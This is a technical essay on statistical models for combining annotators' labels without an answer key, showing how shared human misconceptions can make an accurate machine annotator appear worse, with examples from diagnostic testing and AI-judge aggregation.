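The ambiguity grows when there are more than two labels. A model with 14 labels, like the one for the word "life", has about 87 billion equally good solutions that differ only in which label each class gets. Zhang and colleagues match classes to labels by assuming that annotators, averaged within a group, choose the correct label more often than any particular wrong one. Some members of the group can therefore be poor annotators.

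### Rare labels and uneven errors

The average product can mislead if annotators are more accurate on one label than on the other. Two annotators who vote "no" on everything always agree, so their average product is 1, and the formula would estimate their accuracy as perfect. Subtracting the product of their average votes corrects this and gives the *covariance*. Their average votes are both −1, so the covariance is 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be for votes that carry no information.

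Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, prove that under conditional independence, the covariance of two annotators' votes is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)(1 − b²)

Here p and q are *balanced accuracies*, the average of an annotator's sensitivity and specificity, and b is the frequency of "yes" minus the frequency of "no". When the two labels are equally common, b is zero and the last factor is 1. If only 10% of items are "yes", b is −0.8 and the factor is 0.36, which shrinks every covariance by the same proportion. Applying the three-annotator formula without correcting for this would still rank the annotators correctly, but it would estimate a machine's balanced accuracy as 77% when it is actually 95%, and humans' as about 64% when it is actually 74%.

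Estimating the accuracies themselves requires finding b. When annotators have full confusion matrices, pairwise comparisons can't determine b, no matter how many there are, but the joint votes of three annotators can. If "yes" is rare, the frequencies of the three-way vote combinations are skewed in a way that depends on b.

When there are many annotators, using only three at a time wastes information. Each covariance is the product of two annotators' edges and a common factor, so one number per annotator is enough to generate the whole table of covariances. *Spectral* methods use matrix algebra to recover these numbers from the table. The entries that compare an annotator with themselves don't fit the pattern, so Parisi and colleagues first use the other entries to estimate values that would fit. They then use the recovered numbers as voting weights, choosing the overall sign by assuming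 that most annotators beat chance.

In the independent-errors crowd, these weights are proportional to 0.48 for each human and 0.9 for the machine. They give the machine relatively less influence than the log-odds weights do, but produce the same labels. The machine and two humans outweigh three humans by 1.86 to 1.44, while four humans outweigh the machine and one human by 1.92 to 1.38.

### What researchers have proved

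Researchers have since proved that some procedures find the right parameters under stated conditions. For models with several labels, Zhang and colleagues divide the annotators into three groups and treat each group's average vote as one annotator's. They put the three-way vote frequencies in a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional table, and break it down into one component for each class. This gives the groups' confusion matrices, from which they calculate each annotator's. With enough annotators and items, a single round of EM starting from these matrices labels every item correctly with high probability.

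In practice, the better start makes little difference. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on five real data sets, its error rates were within about one percentage point of those of EM started from a majority vote, and both did better than the majority vote itself. On one of these sets, in which 39 people had labelled 108 pictures of birds, two spectral methods that assume a single accuracy per annotator mislabelled 28% of the pictures, against 24% for the majority vote and 10% to 11% for EM. Zhang and colleagues suspect that real annotators did not meet these methods' idealized assumptions.

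Three-way frequencies are hard to estimate from few items, so Ibrahim and colleagues use only pairwise frequencies. To make up for the lost information, they assume that each class has a specialist, an annotator who rarely gives that label to items of other classes. One very accurate annotator can be the specialist for every class, and nobody has to know in advance who it is. A machine that labels everything is well suited to this role because it shares items with every human. But in their simpler algorithm, a specialist helps to measure only the other annotators, so some of the humans would also have to be specialists to measure the machine. Ibrahim and Fu later relaxed the conditions, so one set of specialists among all the annotators is enough.

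Gao and Zhou studied a crowd in which a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses. With ten such experts among 100 annotators, a majority vote would be wrong on about 15% of items. But the experts would be easy to identify from their agreement rates, since they agree with one another on every item while any other pair agrees on about half. Gao and Zhou's proof that the error rate falls exponentially applies only when the number of items is several times the square of the number of annotators. For 100 annotators, this means about 117,000 items.

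Estimating the annotators' accuracies well depends mostly on having three good annotators. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves that the lowest worst-case error any method can guarantee depends on the reliability of the three most informative annotators and on the average reliability of all of them. It also presents a method based on triplets that achieves this guarantee. Zhang and colleagues' result for the one-coin model has a similar condition. Halving the third-best annotator's distance from guessing can multiply the number of items their proof requires by 64. Accuracies are therefore hard to estimate when the annotators are one excellent machine and several humans who barely beat chance, even if all the errors are independent.

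### How many items it takes

Agreement rates from a finite sample are imprecise. In the independent-errors crowd, the average product for two humans is 0.23, with a standard error of about 0.10 for 100 items and 0.03 for 1,000. With 100 items, the estimate could easily fall between 0.04 and 0.42. We divide by this number to calculate the machine's accuracy, so an estimate near the bottom of that range would give an accuracy far above 100%.

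With 1,000 items and one pair of humans, the machine's estimated accuracy has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. If we treat the five humans as equally accurate and pool all their agreement rates, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points. With an answer key for the same items, it would be 0.7 points. The pooled estimate therefore needs nearly three times as many items to match the precision of an answer key, which is reasonable if labels are cheap and verification is expensive.

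Finding out which annotator is better takes fewer items than measuring how much better. With 100 items, a given human has about a 3% chance of appearing to agree more with a particular colleague than with the machine. With 1,000 items, the chance is negligible.

More items improve the estimated accuracies, but they can improve the labels only up to a limit. Even with exact accuracies, the weighted vote in the independent-errors crowd is right on only 96.3% of items, because six fallible votes provide limited information about each item. Raising that figure requires more annotators or more accurate ones.

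## When shared human errors hide the most accurate annotator

The votes of the independent-errors crowd revealed every annotator's accuracy because each human's mistakes were unrelated to anyone else's. The humans in the shared-misconception crowd are just as accurate individually, but they tend to be wrong about the same things.

Suppose the items are short factual claims that the annotators mark true or false. Four fifths of the claims are ordinary, and each human labels 90% of them correctly. The rest are misleading, like "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which sounds right to many people although the capital is Canberra. Each human labels 10% of these correctly. The machine labels 95% of each kind correctly. Misleading claims are equally common among true and false claims.

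### The same formula, the opposite ranking

A human and the machine still agree on 71.6% of items, since their errors remain unrelated. But two humans now agree on 82% of items instead of 61.5%. On an ordinary item, both are usually right, and on a misleading item, both are usually wrong. The average product of two humans' votes therefore rises from 0.2304 to 0.64, and the three-annotator formula gives

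machine's edge² = (0.432 × 0.432) / 0.64 = 0.2916

The formula gives the machine an edge of 0.54, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 77%. For a human, the squared edge is 0.64 × 0.432 / 0.432 = 0.64, so the edge is 0.8 and the estimated accuracy is 90%. The formula therefore wrongly ranks the machine below the humans. The numerator for the machine is the same as in the independent-errors crowd, so its estimated accuracy fell by 18 percentage points only because the humans agreed more with one another.

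If each human's overall accuracy stays at 74%, the formula ranks the humans above the machine once more than about 13.5% of items are misleading, well short of a fifth. At 13.5%, two humans agree with each other as often as each agrees with the machine. When 10% of items are misleading, the formula still ranks the machine first, but it estimates accuracies of 86% for the machine and 80% for the humans, a much smaller gap than the true one.

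Humans sometimes agree more with the machine than with each other, as they did in *Essential-Web v1.0*. Errors that only the humans share can't produce this pattern, because they raise human-human agreement and make the machine look worse. If the humans still agree more with the machine despite such errors, the machine is more accurate than they are. But this conclusion can be wrong if the machine shares the humans' misconceptions. A machine that labels 90% of ordinary items correctly and gets every misleading item wrong is only 72% accurate, slightly worse than a human. Yet it agrees with each human on 83.6% of items, more than the 82% on which two humans agree.

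### What the latent class turns out to be

Let Z be the answer that an item suggests to people. Z is the true label on an ordinary item and the opposite label on a misleading one. For the claim about Sydney, Z is "true".

Each human votes for Z 90% of the time on both kinds of item. The other 10% of votes reflect individual lapses, or perhaps individual knowledge, and these are independent across humans, so once Z is known, one human's vote doesn't help predict another's. The machine votes for Z on 77% of items, either because it is right about an ordinary item (0.8 × 0.95, or 76% of all items) or because it is wrong about a misleading one (0.2 × 0.05, or 1%). Given Z, its vote is also independent of the humans' votes, because the humans depart from Z equally often on both kinds of item.

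The votes therefore satisfy every assumption of the Dawid-Skene model, with Z, the human consensus, as the latent class in place of the true label. The "accuracies" of 90% and 77% that the formula returned are the rates at which the annotators vote for Z.

When annotators share errors, the usual symptoms include poor fit and spurious extra classes, according to *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis*. Here, however, the two-class model exactly predicts the frequency of every possible combination of the six votes, so its fit would not alert an investigator to the shared errors.

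Suppose a third crowd has five humans who really are 90% accurate and a machine that really is 77% accurate, and all their errors are independent. This crowd would produce the same combinations of votes in the same proportions as the shared-misconception crowd, so no statistic calculated from the votes could tell the two apart. Someone who saw only the votes would probably believe that the humans were competent and the machine mediocre, and for many real machines that would be correct.

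In some tasks, the investigator wants to know Z itself, such as whether typical readers would find a sentence insulting, and the model recovers it on about 99% of items. The model fails only when the investigator treats Z as the answer to a factual question, such as one about Canberra.

### What happens to the labels

With these estimates, each human's vote has a weight of 2.20 and the machine's has a weight of 1.21. Even if the humans split 3–2 and the machine votes with the minority, those three votes total 5.60, against 6.59 for the majority. The weighted vote therefore always follows the human majority. It is right on 79.5% of items, although the model's probabilities imply an accuracy of 99.1%.

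The table shows the items on which the machine opposes the human majority.

| Human split | Items per 10,000 | Model's probability for the majority's label | How often that label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 230 | 73% | 13% |
| 4–1 | 758 | 99.5% | 17% |
| 5–0 | 1,358 | 99.99% | 17% |

The vote overrules the machine on 2,346 of 10,000 items, and the machine is right on 1,949 of those. The model is most confident when the humans are unanimous, but even then their label is wrong about five times in six.

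For someone who knows how the crowd works, the best possible rule is to copy the machine, even when all five humans disagree with it. The machine is right on 95% of items, so its vote gives its answer odds of 19 to 1. Five unanimous humans give their answer odds of only about 4 to 1, because one item in five misleads nearly all of them.

Knowing the true accuracies would not be enough, because a voting rule that treats the votes as independent would still count one misconception up to five times. With the correct figures of 74% and 95%, this rule would let the machine's label override a 3–2 human majority but not a larger one, and it would be right on 81.2% of items.

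*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a smaller example with three AI judges, two of which tend to vote alike while the third tends to differ from them. For one combination of votes, treating the judges' errors as independent gives "yes" a probability of 96.8%, even with each judge's correct error rates. The true probability is 3.8%, because that combination almost never occurs when the answer is "yes".

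Real data show a milder version of the problem. In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) studied about a hundred programs that detect cancer mutations in DNA, using three data sets with known correct answers. Groups of programs made strongly related errors. On one data set, a weighted vote that assumed independence had a balanced error (the average of its error rates on the two classes) of 2.8%, against 1.8% for the best single program. The vote's error was still 2.8% when it used the programs' exact accuracies instead of estimates. On the other two data sets, the same vote matched or slightly beat the best program, so shared errors do not always make the vote less accurate than the best program.

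### Why more data and more humans do not help

Here, more items strengthen the bad estimate instead of correcting it, as they usually would. If errors were independent, the true accuracies of 74% and 95% would imply that two humans agree on 61.5% of items, but they agree on 82%. The votes are therefore more probable under the wrong accuracies than under the true ones, and each new item multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.7 on average. After 20 items, the ratio is typically nearly 30,000.

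A better starting point for EM doesn't help either. Suppose we start it from the true accuracies, with so many items that chance plays no part. The first pass lowers the machine's estimated accuracy from 95% to 83% and raises the humans' from 74% to 86%. The second pass brings the machine's estimate to within a percentage point of 77% and the humans' to within a point of 90%.

In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 data sets in which two of four diagnostic tests tended to miss the same patients, and fitted a model that assumed independence. The 95% intervals for the sensitivities of the two related tests should have contained the true values in about 95% of data sets, but did so in only about 18% overall and about 5% of those with 5,000 patients. Larger samples narrowed the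 intervals without moving them closer to the true values.

Recruiting more humans has a similar effect. In the independent-errors crowd, expanding from five humans to 25 would raise the accuracy of the human majority from 88.6% to 99.5%. In the shared-misconception crowd, it would rise from 79.5% to 80% and could never go higher, because additional votes only give a better estimate of Z, what people think of an item, and Z is wrong on a fifth of items. To help, more careful humans would need to know something the others don't, rather than just vote for Z more consistently.

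Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. In their construction, every judge does better than chance, but on items of one class the judges lean together, usually towards the right answer and sometimes towards the wrong one. As the number of judges grows, the error of a vote that assumes independence settles at the share of items on which they lean the wrong way. An ideal rule that accounts for how the judges depend on one another can reduce its error to zero, because only items of that class produce lopsided votes, so a lopsided vote in either direction identifies the class. In the shared-misconception crowd, a lopsided vote doesn't identify the misconception, because the humans are just as unanimous about Sydney as about an ordinary claim.

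### Evidence from medicine

Diagnostic testing has a close parallel, with several similar tests in place of the humans and one different test in place of the machine. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated this situation. Each of their 1,000 data sets contained 500 patients, half of them infected. Four tests resembled blood tests for antibodies, and the fifth resembled a culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a sample. All five had a typical sensitivity of 65%. Typical specificity was 90% for the blood tests and 99% for the culture.

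In one scenario, some infected patients were harder than others for all four blood tests to detect, while the culture's errors were independent. Keddie and colleagues fitted a model that assumed all five tests erred independently, and its 95% interval for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of runs. The interval from a model that allowed the blood tests to share errors among infected patients contained it in 96.9%. When the blood tests also shared errors among uninfected patients, the independence model's interval contained the true value in 12.5% of runs.

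The independence model underestimated the culture's specificity, even though the culture was the only test whose errors were unrelated to the others'. The cause is probably the same one that lowers the machine's estimated accuracy. When all four blood tests miss an infected patient, the model tends to classify that patient as uninfected and so counts a positive culture as a false positive. The model's estimates for the blood tests were better, with intervals that contained the true specificity about 95% of the time and the true sensitivity about 80% of the time.

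Keddie and colleagues also reanalysed real data from 320 feverish adults tested for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, at a hospital in northeast Thailand. The tests were again four blood tests and a culture, and every model assumed that a positive culture was always correct. When the model assumed that the tests' errors were independent, the culture's estimated sensitivity was 61%. When the model allowed the blood tests to share errors in both infected and uninfected patients, that estimate rose to 67%, and the estimated specificities of three of the blood tests fell by 10 or 11 percentage points. Presumably, the first model treated some patients with several positive blood tests and a negative culture as infections that the culture had missed, while the second treated them as false positives shared by the blood tests.

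The second, richer model also fitted better. All five tests were positive in 69 patients, but the independence model predicted only 49. The richer model came closer, and it had the best predictive performance of the six models that Keddie and colleagues compared. But the two models' intervals for the culture's sensitivity overlap widely, at 53% to 69% under independence and 57% to 79% under the richer model. The better fit supports the richer model's estimates but does not verify them, because no one knows which patients were truly infected.

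In the same study, Keddie and colleagues compared the independence model with the traditional practice of treating the culture as perfect and scoring the blood tests against it. The traditional practice underestimated the blood tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points, and its interval missed the true value in every run. They conclude that assuming independence, even falsely, is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

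In the shared-misconception crowd, the model has almost no advantage over scoring everyone against the human majority. Majority scoring gave the machine 76.5% and each human 90.2%, close to the model's 77% and 90%. The methods nearly agree because the majority label of five such humans is almost always the same as Z.

### Adding a second machine

If we add a second machine that is also 95% accurate, with errors unrelated to those of the first machine or the humans, the two machines agree on 90.5% of items. A model whose latent class is Z predicts only 64.6%, since it treats each machine as an annotator who departs from Z on 23% of items independently of the other. The model could fit one machine's labels by treating it as a poor annotator of Z, but it can't account for two machines that often depart from Z on the same items. A few dozen items would be enough to reveal the mismatch.

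The misfit appears between the machines, even though their errors are independent. An investigator could easily conclude that the machines share errors and allow for this in the model. The revised model would fit very well, but its estimate of the true label would still be the human consensus.

Okkaoglu and colleagues found that this kind of mistake is common. They examined the standard checks for shared errors, which compare the observed relationship between each pair of tests with the one the fitted model predicts. The most widely used check flagged the two tests that shared errors in only 12.1% of data sets, but flagged the other two, whose errors were independent, in 64.9%. They attribute this to the model adjusting its estimates to match the pair that agrees most, which is usually the pair with shared errors, so that the misfit appears in other pairs. In one setting, the model predicted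 86% agreement for the tests with shared errors, which agreed on 87% of patients, and 79% for the unrelated pair, which agreed on 82%.

With five humans and two machines, the larger group determines the latent class. The votes are more probable if the class is Z than if it is the true label, because using Z violates the independence assumption for only one pair of machines, while using the true label violates it for ten pairs of humans. With enough additional machines, the preference would reverse, and the class would become whatever the machines agree on. That would be the right answer in this example, but it would result from the number of machines rather than their accuracy.

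The votes do show that there are two patterns, one followed by the humans and one by the machines, which differ on a fifth of the items. They fit at least three accounts of the truth:

- The machines' pattern is the truth. Each machine is then 95% accurate and each human 74%.
- The humans' pattern is the truth. Each human is then 90% accurate, and the machines are 77% accurate and share most of their errors.
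- Neither pattern is the truth, and each is right on about 89% of items. Each machine is then about 85% accurate and each human about 81%.

All three accounts predict exactly the same votes. Jaffe and colleagues describe each such group as having a "teacher", a hidden source whose answers its members reproduce imperfectly. The teachers take the place of individual annotators in the Dawid-Skene model. Here the seven annotators have only two teachers, so they supply only as many independent opinions about the truth as two annotators would, and two are normally too few to show which is more accurate.

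The second account is plausible because AI models do share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best model was right on 90.5% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, so the other models sometimes outvoted the most accurate one when it was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In one comparison, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

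Choosing models from different companies is therefore only a partial safeguard. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a model from OpenAI and three from Anthropic all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. The sample is too small to measure how much the companies' models have in common, but the paper also found that the models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared.

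More elaborate models can separate several hidden patterns, but we still need a reason to call one of them the truth. In *CARE*, a method for combining the scores of AI judges, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) state this as a separate problem from finding the patterns. By default, one version of their method assumes that true quality is the pattern that accounts for the most shared variation among the judges, because biases are expected to be weaker or affect only some of them. With five humans and two machines, that rule would favour the humans' pattern. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of items that people have rated. This is reasonable if the machines have the suspected bias, such as a preference for long answers. But if the humans share the misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia, new human raters would confirm it, so the extra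 items would need verified labels.

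## Choosing a richer model: difficulty, careless annotators and shared errors

The Dawid-Skene model gives an annotator the same error rates on every item of the same true class, so it cannot represent an item that is hard for everyone or one that misleads most people. Statisticians have extended the model in several ways, and each extension changes how much weight an accurate annotator's label gets when everyone else disagrees with it.

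### Item difficulty

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD in 2009. It gives each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness β:

P(vote is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

The log odds of a right vote are the annotator's ability, α, times the item's easiness, β. An annotator with zero ability is guessing, and one with negative ability is usually wrong. Easiness is always positive. As it approaches zero, even the best annotator's chance of labelling the item correctly falls towards 50%. The annotators can be people or automatic classifiers.

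GLAD repairs the Dawid-Skene model's habit of treating an error on a hard item like an error on an easy one. In one simulation, Whitehill and colleagues had 50 annotators label 1,000 images, half of them easy. Everyone was right about the easy images, while on the hard ones good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, the Dawid-Skene model 8.4% and the majority vote 11.2%. (The paper puts the ratio of good to bad annotators at 25 to 1. A majority that included 48 good annotators would almost never err, so the ratio must be the other way round, with about two good annotators among the 50.)

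Annotators sorted photographs of smiles into genuine and social ones. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the images, compared with 72% for the majority vote. GLAD also did better than the majority vote in a second test, which used computer-drawn creatures whose true sex was known from how they were drawn.

A minority can win under GLAD, but only through superior ability. With two equally common labels, the log odds of "yes" for an item are

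β × (sum of α over the yes voters − sum of α over the no voters)

Because β multiplies the whole difference, difficulty changes the model's confidence in an item's label but not which label is more probable. An outvoted machine's label still wins only if the machine's ability exceeds the majority's surplus, just as its weight had to in the Dawid-Skene model.

Difficulty does affect the estimated abilities, and it can lower the estimate for an annotator who disagrees with all the others. When five humans agree, the item's estimated difficulty tends to be low. Under the model, a machine that is right 95% of the time when β is 1 is right 99.7% of the time when β is 2, so an error is about 18 times less probable. If the model's estimated label matches the humans', the machine's disagreement on such an item lowers its estimated ability more than it would on a hard item.

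GLAD also cannot represent a misleading item. An annotator with positive ability α always has at least a 50% chance of being right, however hard the item is, and one with negative ability is below 50% on every item. The humans in the shared-misconception crowd do better than chance on ordinary items and worse on misleading ones, and no single value of α can produce that pattern while β stays positive. GLAD can still fit the crowd's votes well by making all items equally easy and taking the human consensus as the latent class, which leads to the same wrong conclusion as the Dawid-Skene model.

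Allowing negative values of β would not solve this. A true label of "yes" with a β of 2 gives each possible vote the same probability as a true label of "no" with a β of −2, so the votes on an item would no longer favour either label. An investigator could break the tie by exempting the machine from β, but that assumes the machine is not misled.

In *Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models*, Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan list the inability to model interaction effects as one shortcoming of existing methods. An interaction means that an item is easy for one annotator and hard for another. GLAD gives each item a single β, so the order of difficulty is the same for every competent annotator, but the items that are hard for a machine may well differ from those that are hard for a person.

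### Careless votes

Some paid annotators click the first option without reading the item. MACE, which Hovy and colleagues published in 2013 and which Balasubramanian and colleagues class with models for detecting spammers and adversaries, treats each vote as either sincere or careless. A sincere vote is always right. A careless vote ignores the item and follows the annotator's habits. If c is the annotator's share of careless votes and s(l) is how often a careless vote is l, then

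P(vote l | class k) = (1 − c) × [1 if l = k, otherwise 0] + c × s(l)

This takes far fewer numbers than a full confusion matrix. With 14 labels, as for the word "life", the model needs 14 numbers per annotator instead of 182. The model also identifies anyone who always clicks the same option. It treats all of that person's votes as careless, so they have no effect on the estimated labels.

Under this model, two sincere votes can't differ, so every disagreement means that at least one annotator was careless. If there are two labels and careless votes are coin tosses, an annotator who is careless at rate c has accuracy 1 − c/2, and the model becomes the one-coin model. In the independent-errors crowd, it would classify the humans as careless on 52% of items and the machine on 10%. In the shared-misconception crowd, it would classify the humans as careless on 20% and the machine on 46%. The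 humans may have answered the question about Sydney sincerely, but the model doesn't allow for sincere mistakes. Because the humans agree, it treats most of their shared mistakes as sincere, correct votes and the machine's corrections as careless.

### Should the machine share a prior with the humans?

When each annotator has labelled few items, estimates of their individual accuracy are noisy. A *hierarchical* model makes them less noisy by assuming that the annotators' accuracies come from a common distribution, whose average and spread it usually estimates from the group. An annotator with few labels then gets an estimate near the average. This is sensible for a new worker who happens to get the first ten items right, but it also lowers the estimate for an annotator who really is exceptional.

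Suppose that in earlier projects, people's log odds of being right had a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so about two thirds of them were between 68% and 79% accurate. A machine now labels 95 of 100 verified items correctly. If the investigator treats it as a member of that population, its estimated accuracy is about 86%, and the weight of its vote falls from 2.94 to 1.84. With 950 correct labels out of 1,000, the estimate rises to 93%. Without verified labels, each item gives less information about accuracy, so the prior would have more influence.

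Giving all annotators a common prior assumes that, before seeing any votes, we have no reason to expect one to differ from another. That may be reasonable for five people from the same labelling service, but not for those people and a machine, so the machine should have its own prior. This is easy in principle. Balasubramanian and colleagues write the independence model with separate priors for each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Whitehill and colleagues give all abilities in GLAD the same normal prior, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, although their method would allow different ones.

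A wide prior on the machine's accuracy lets the votes determine the estimate. A narrow prior centred on 95% needs support from outside the votes, such as verified results on similar items. Otherwise, the investigator has simply assumed that the machine is accurate. If the model assumed independent errors, even a strongly favourable prior would not stop it from underrating the machine in the shared-misconception crowd. The votes on fewer than 30 items would outweigh a prior that made the true accuracies a million times more probable than the wrong ones.

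None of these extensions is always the best choice. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) cites controlled evaluations in which no method did best for all kinds of sources. The paper also shows how much the results depend on whether the agents' errors are independent. On simulated answers from 13 agents with unrelated errors, the Dawid-Skene model was right on 99.2% of questions and the majority vote on 97.8%. On real answers from 13 AI agents, many of them built on the same underlying model, the majority vote did better, with 62.4% against 50.0% for the Dawid-Skene model.

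### Random effects

A *random effect* is an unobserved quantity that differs from item to item and influences several annotators at once. For diagnostic tests, it might be the amount of bacteria in a patient's sample. The chance that test k detects an infection is then

P(test k is positive | infected, u) = Φ(aₖ + σu)

Here u follows a standard normal distribution across patients, σ sets the strength of the effect, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts any number into a probability. The tests err independently once both the class and u are fixed. Since u is unknown, the model averages over its possible values, which makes the tests' errors correlated.

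Unlike GLAD, this formula allows a good annotator to do worse than chance on some items. If σ is 1.6, a test that detects 97% of infections overall detects about 64% in patients two standard deviations below the average and 33% in those 2.5 below it. The formula can help a lone accurate annotator who disagrees with several others, because one low value of u can explain why the others all made the same mistake. Their unanimous vote then counts for less than the same number of independent votes. This works only if the investigator attaches the random effect to the right annotators.

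Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, compared three latent class models using results from five tests for Campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. The samples came from 623 patients in Bordeaux and Lyon. One test was a bacterial culture, one detected the bacterium's DNA, and three used antibodies to detect its proteins. The first model assumed the errors were independent, the second gave all five tests a shared random effect, and the third gave one only to the antibody tests.

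The third model fitted best. On the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, it scored 29.6 points better than the independence model and 12.0 better than the model with an effect on all five tests. The third model estimated the culture's sensitivity at 82.1% (95% interval 70.2% to 90.1%). For the two best antibody tests, it estimated sensitivities of 98.5% and 97.2%, and specificities of 97.9% and 99.1%.

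These accuracy estimates depend on the assumptions. Using the culture as the reference label makes its sensitivity 100% by definition, and it lowered the estimated sensitivity and specificity of all the other tests. Allowing for shared errors can also change the estimates, as it did for the melioidosis tests.

Sometimes only the culture disagreed with the other tests, and the model usually estimated that the culture was wrong. The biology supports this, because Campylobacter is fragile and can stop growing after too long in ordinary air, so a culture can easily miss it. A positive culture, however, is almost always right unless the sample was contaminated. The model may still have favored the three antibody tests over the culture only because there were three of them. When Asselineau and colleagues removed them one at a time, the estimates hardly changed, but each removal still left two similar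 tests in the model.

### Couplings between judges

A random effect ties a whole group of annotators together. The *Ising models* of Balasubramanian and colleagues, which physicists first used to describe magnets, describe the dependence between each pair. Let vⱼ be 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 if the judge votes "no". For items of class y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp(∑ⱼ hⱼ(y)vⱼ + ∑ⱼ‹ₖ Wⱼₖ(y)vⱼvₖ)

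The number hⱼ sets how readily judge j votes "yes". The *coupling* Wⱼₖ matters only when both j and k vote "yes". A positive coupling makes that combination more probable, and a negative one less probable. For example, a coupling of 1.1 triples its relative probability. If all couplings are zero, the judges err independently.

To find the best label, we compare the probability of the votes under the two classes:

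log odds of "yes" = b + ∑ⱼ aⱼvⱼ + ∑ⱼ‹ₖ (Wⱼₖ(yes) − Wⱼₖ(no))vⱼvₖ

where aⱼ = hⱼ(yes) − hⱼ(no) and b is a constant. The last sum contains products of two votes, so the rule is quadratic. If the couplings are the same for both classes, these products cancel, leaving an ordinary weighted vote whose weights allow for redundancy between judges. If the couplings differ, the way the judges agree is itself evidence about the label.

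Suppose two judges each vote "yes" half the time regardless of the truth, and they agree on 90% of items whose true label is "yes" but only 50% of items whose true label is "no". Either vote alone is uninformative, but agreement, even on "no", favours "yes" by 1.8 to 1, and disagreement favours "no" by 5 to 1. No weighted vote can express this rule, because it would have to score both unanimous votes higher than both split votes.

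The same mechanism underlies the theorem in which independence-based voting keeps failing even though every judge beats chance. With one choice of parameters, its formulas give each judge a sensitivity and a specificity of about 80%. On "no" items, about 20% of a very large panel votes "yes". On "yes" items, strong couplings make the judges nearly unanimous: 93% vote "yes" on about 85% of these items, but only 7% do so on the other 15%.

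A voting rule that assumes independence counts a vote in which 7% of judges say "yes" as overwhelming evidence for "no". It therefore mislabels 15% of "yes" items, or 7.6% of all items if the labels are equally common, no matter how many judges vote. A rule that accounts for the couplings would count such a lopsided vote as evidence for "yes".

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a similar result for judges who share a random effect, where the independence rule can also stay worse than the best rule however many judges vote. They also show that a weak random effect produces nearly the same votes as an Ising model with the same couplings for both classes, where each coupling is the product of the two judges' sensitivities to the effect. The two families therefore overlap, but an Ising model with different couplings for each class is more flexible.

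That flexibility requires more data. With six judges, the independence model has 13 unknowns, the model with common couplings has 28, and the model with separate couplings has 43. Six judges can produce 64 vote combinations, which give 63 independent frequencies. Five judges give 31 frequencies, the same as the number of unknowns in the model with separate couplings, and four judges give too few for that model. The theorems apply to an ideal rule that uses the true parameters, and Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open whether the approximate version of EM they use in practice finds those parameters.

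They tested the models on three tasks, using six AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The table gives the share of labels that matched the reference.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same couplings for both classes | Separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Is the comment toxic? | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
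| Is the summary correct? | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The improvements are fairly large, but the reference labels differ in quality. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had marked it toxic, so that result measures how well the models recover a human majority. It cannot show whether they would recognize a judge who was right when most people were wrong. The summaries provide better evidence because the incorrect ones were written to contain factual errors, so the right answers were known in advance. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tuned the methods' settings by hand for the best performance, which someone without reference labels could not do.

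### Checking for shared errors

Investigators can check any of these models by comparing its predictions about the votes with the observed votes. The standard pairwise check uses the *residual correlation*, which is the observed correlation between two annotators' votes minus the correlation the fitted model predicts.

A second check compares the observed and predicted counts of each complete pattern of votes. In the Campylobacter study, 41 patients tested positive on all five tests. The independence model predicted 34.2 such patients, the model with an effect on all tests 42.4, and the model with an effect on the antibody tests 40.2. Investigators often combine the differences across all patterns using the chi-squared statistic, which adds up (observed − predicted)²/predicted.

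The usual significance thresholds for this statistic assume that every pattern is reasonably common. Of the 32 patterns possible with five tests, only 17 occurred, and only ten occurred in three or more patients. Asselineau and colleagues found that significance tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% had rates between 0.2% and 11.6%. They therefore simulated 500 data sets from each fitted model to see how large a discrepancy chance alone would produce. By this standard, the data contradicted the independence model and the model with an effect on all tests. The model with an effect on the antibody tests narrowly passed, though two pairs of tests still showed some unexplained dependence.

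The third check is to fit the model from many starting points, since a poor local maximum can look like a failure of the model itself. Asselineau and colleagues used 100 starting points. Trying different software can also help, because in their simulations of the model with an effect on all tests, one standard program gave biased estimates while another gave accurate ones.

The table shows how often such checks detected shared errors in simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues. Each figure is the share of data sets in which a check indicated a problem with the independence model.

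| Data sets | Any residual correlation | Chi-squared statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 68% |
| 500 patients | 59% | 51% |
| 5,000 patients | 87% | 81% |

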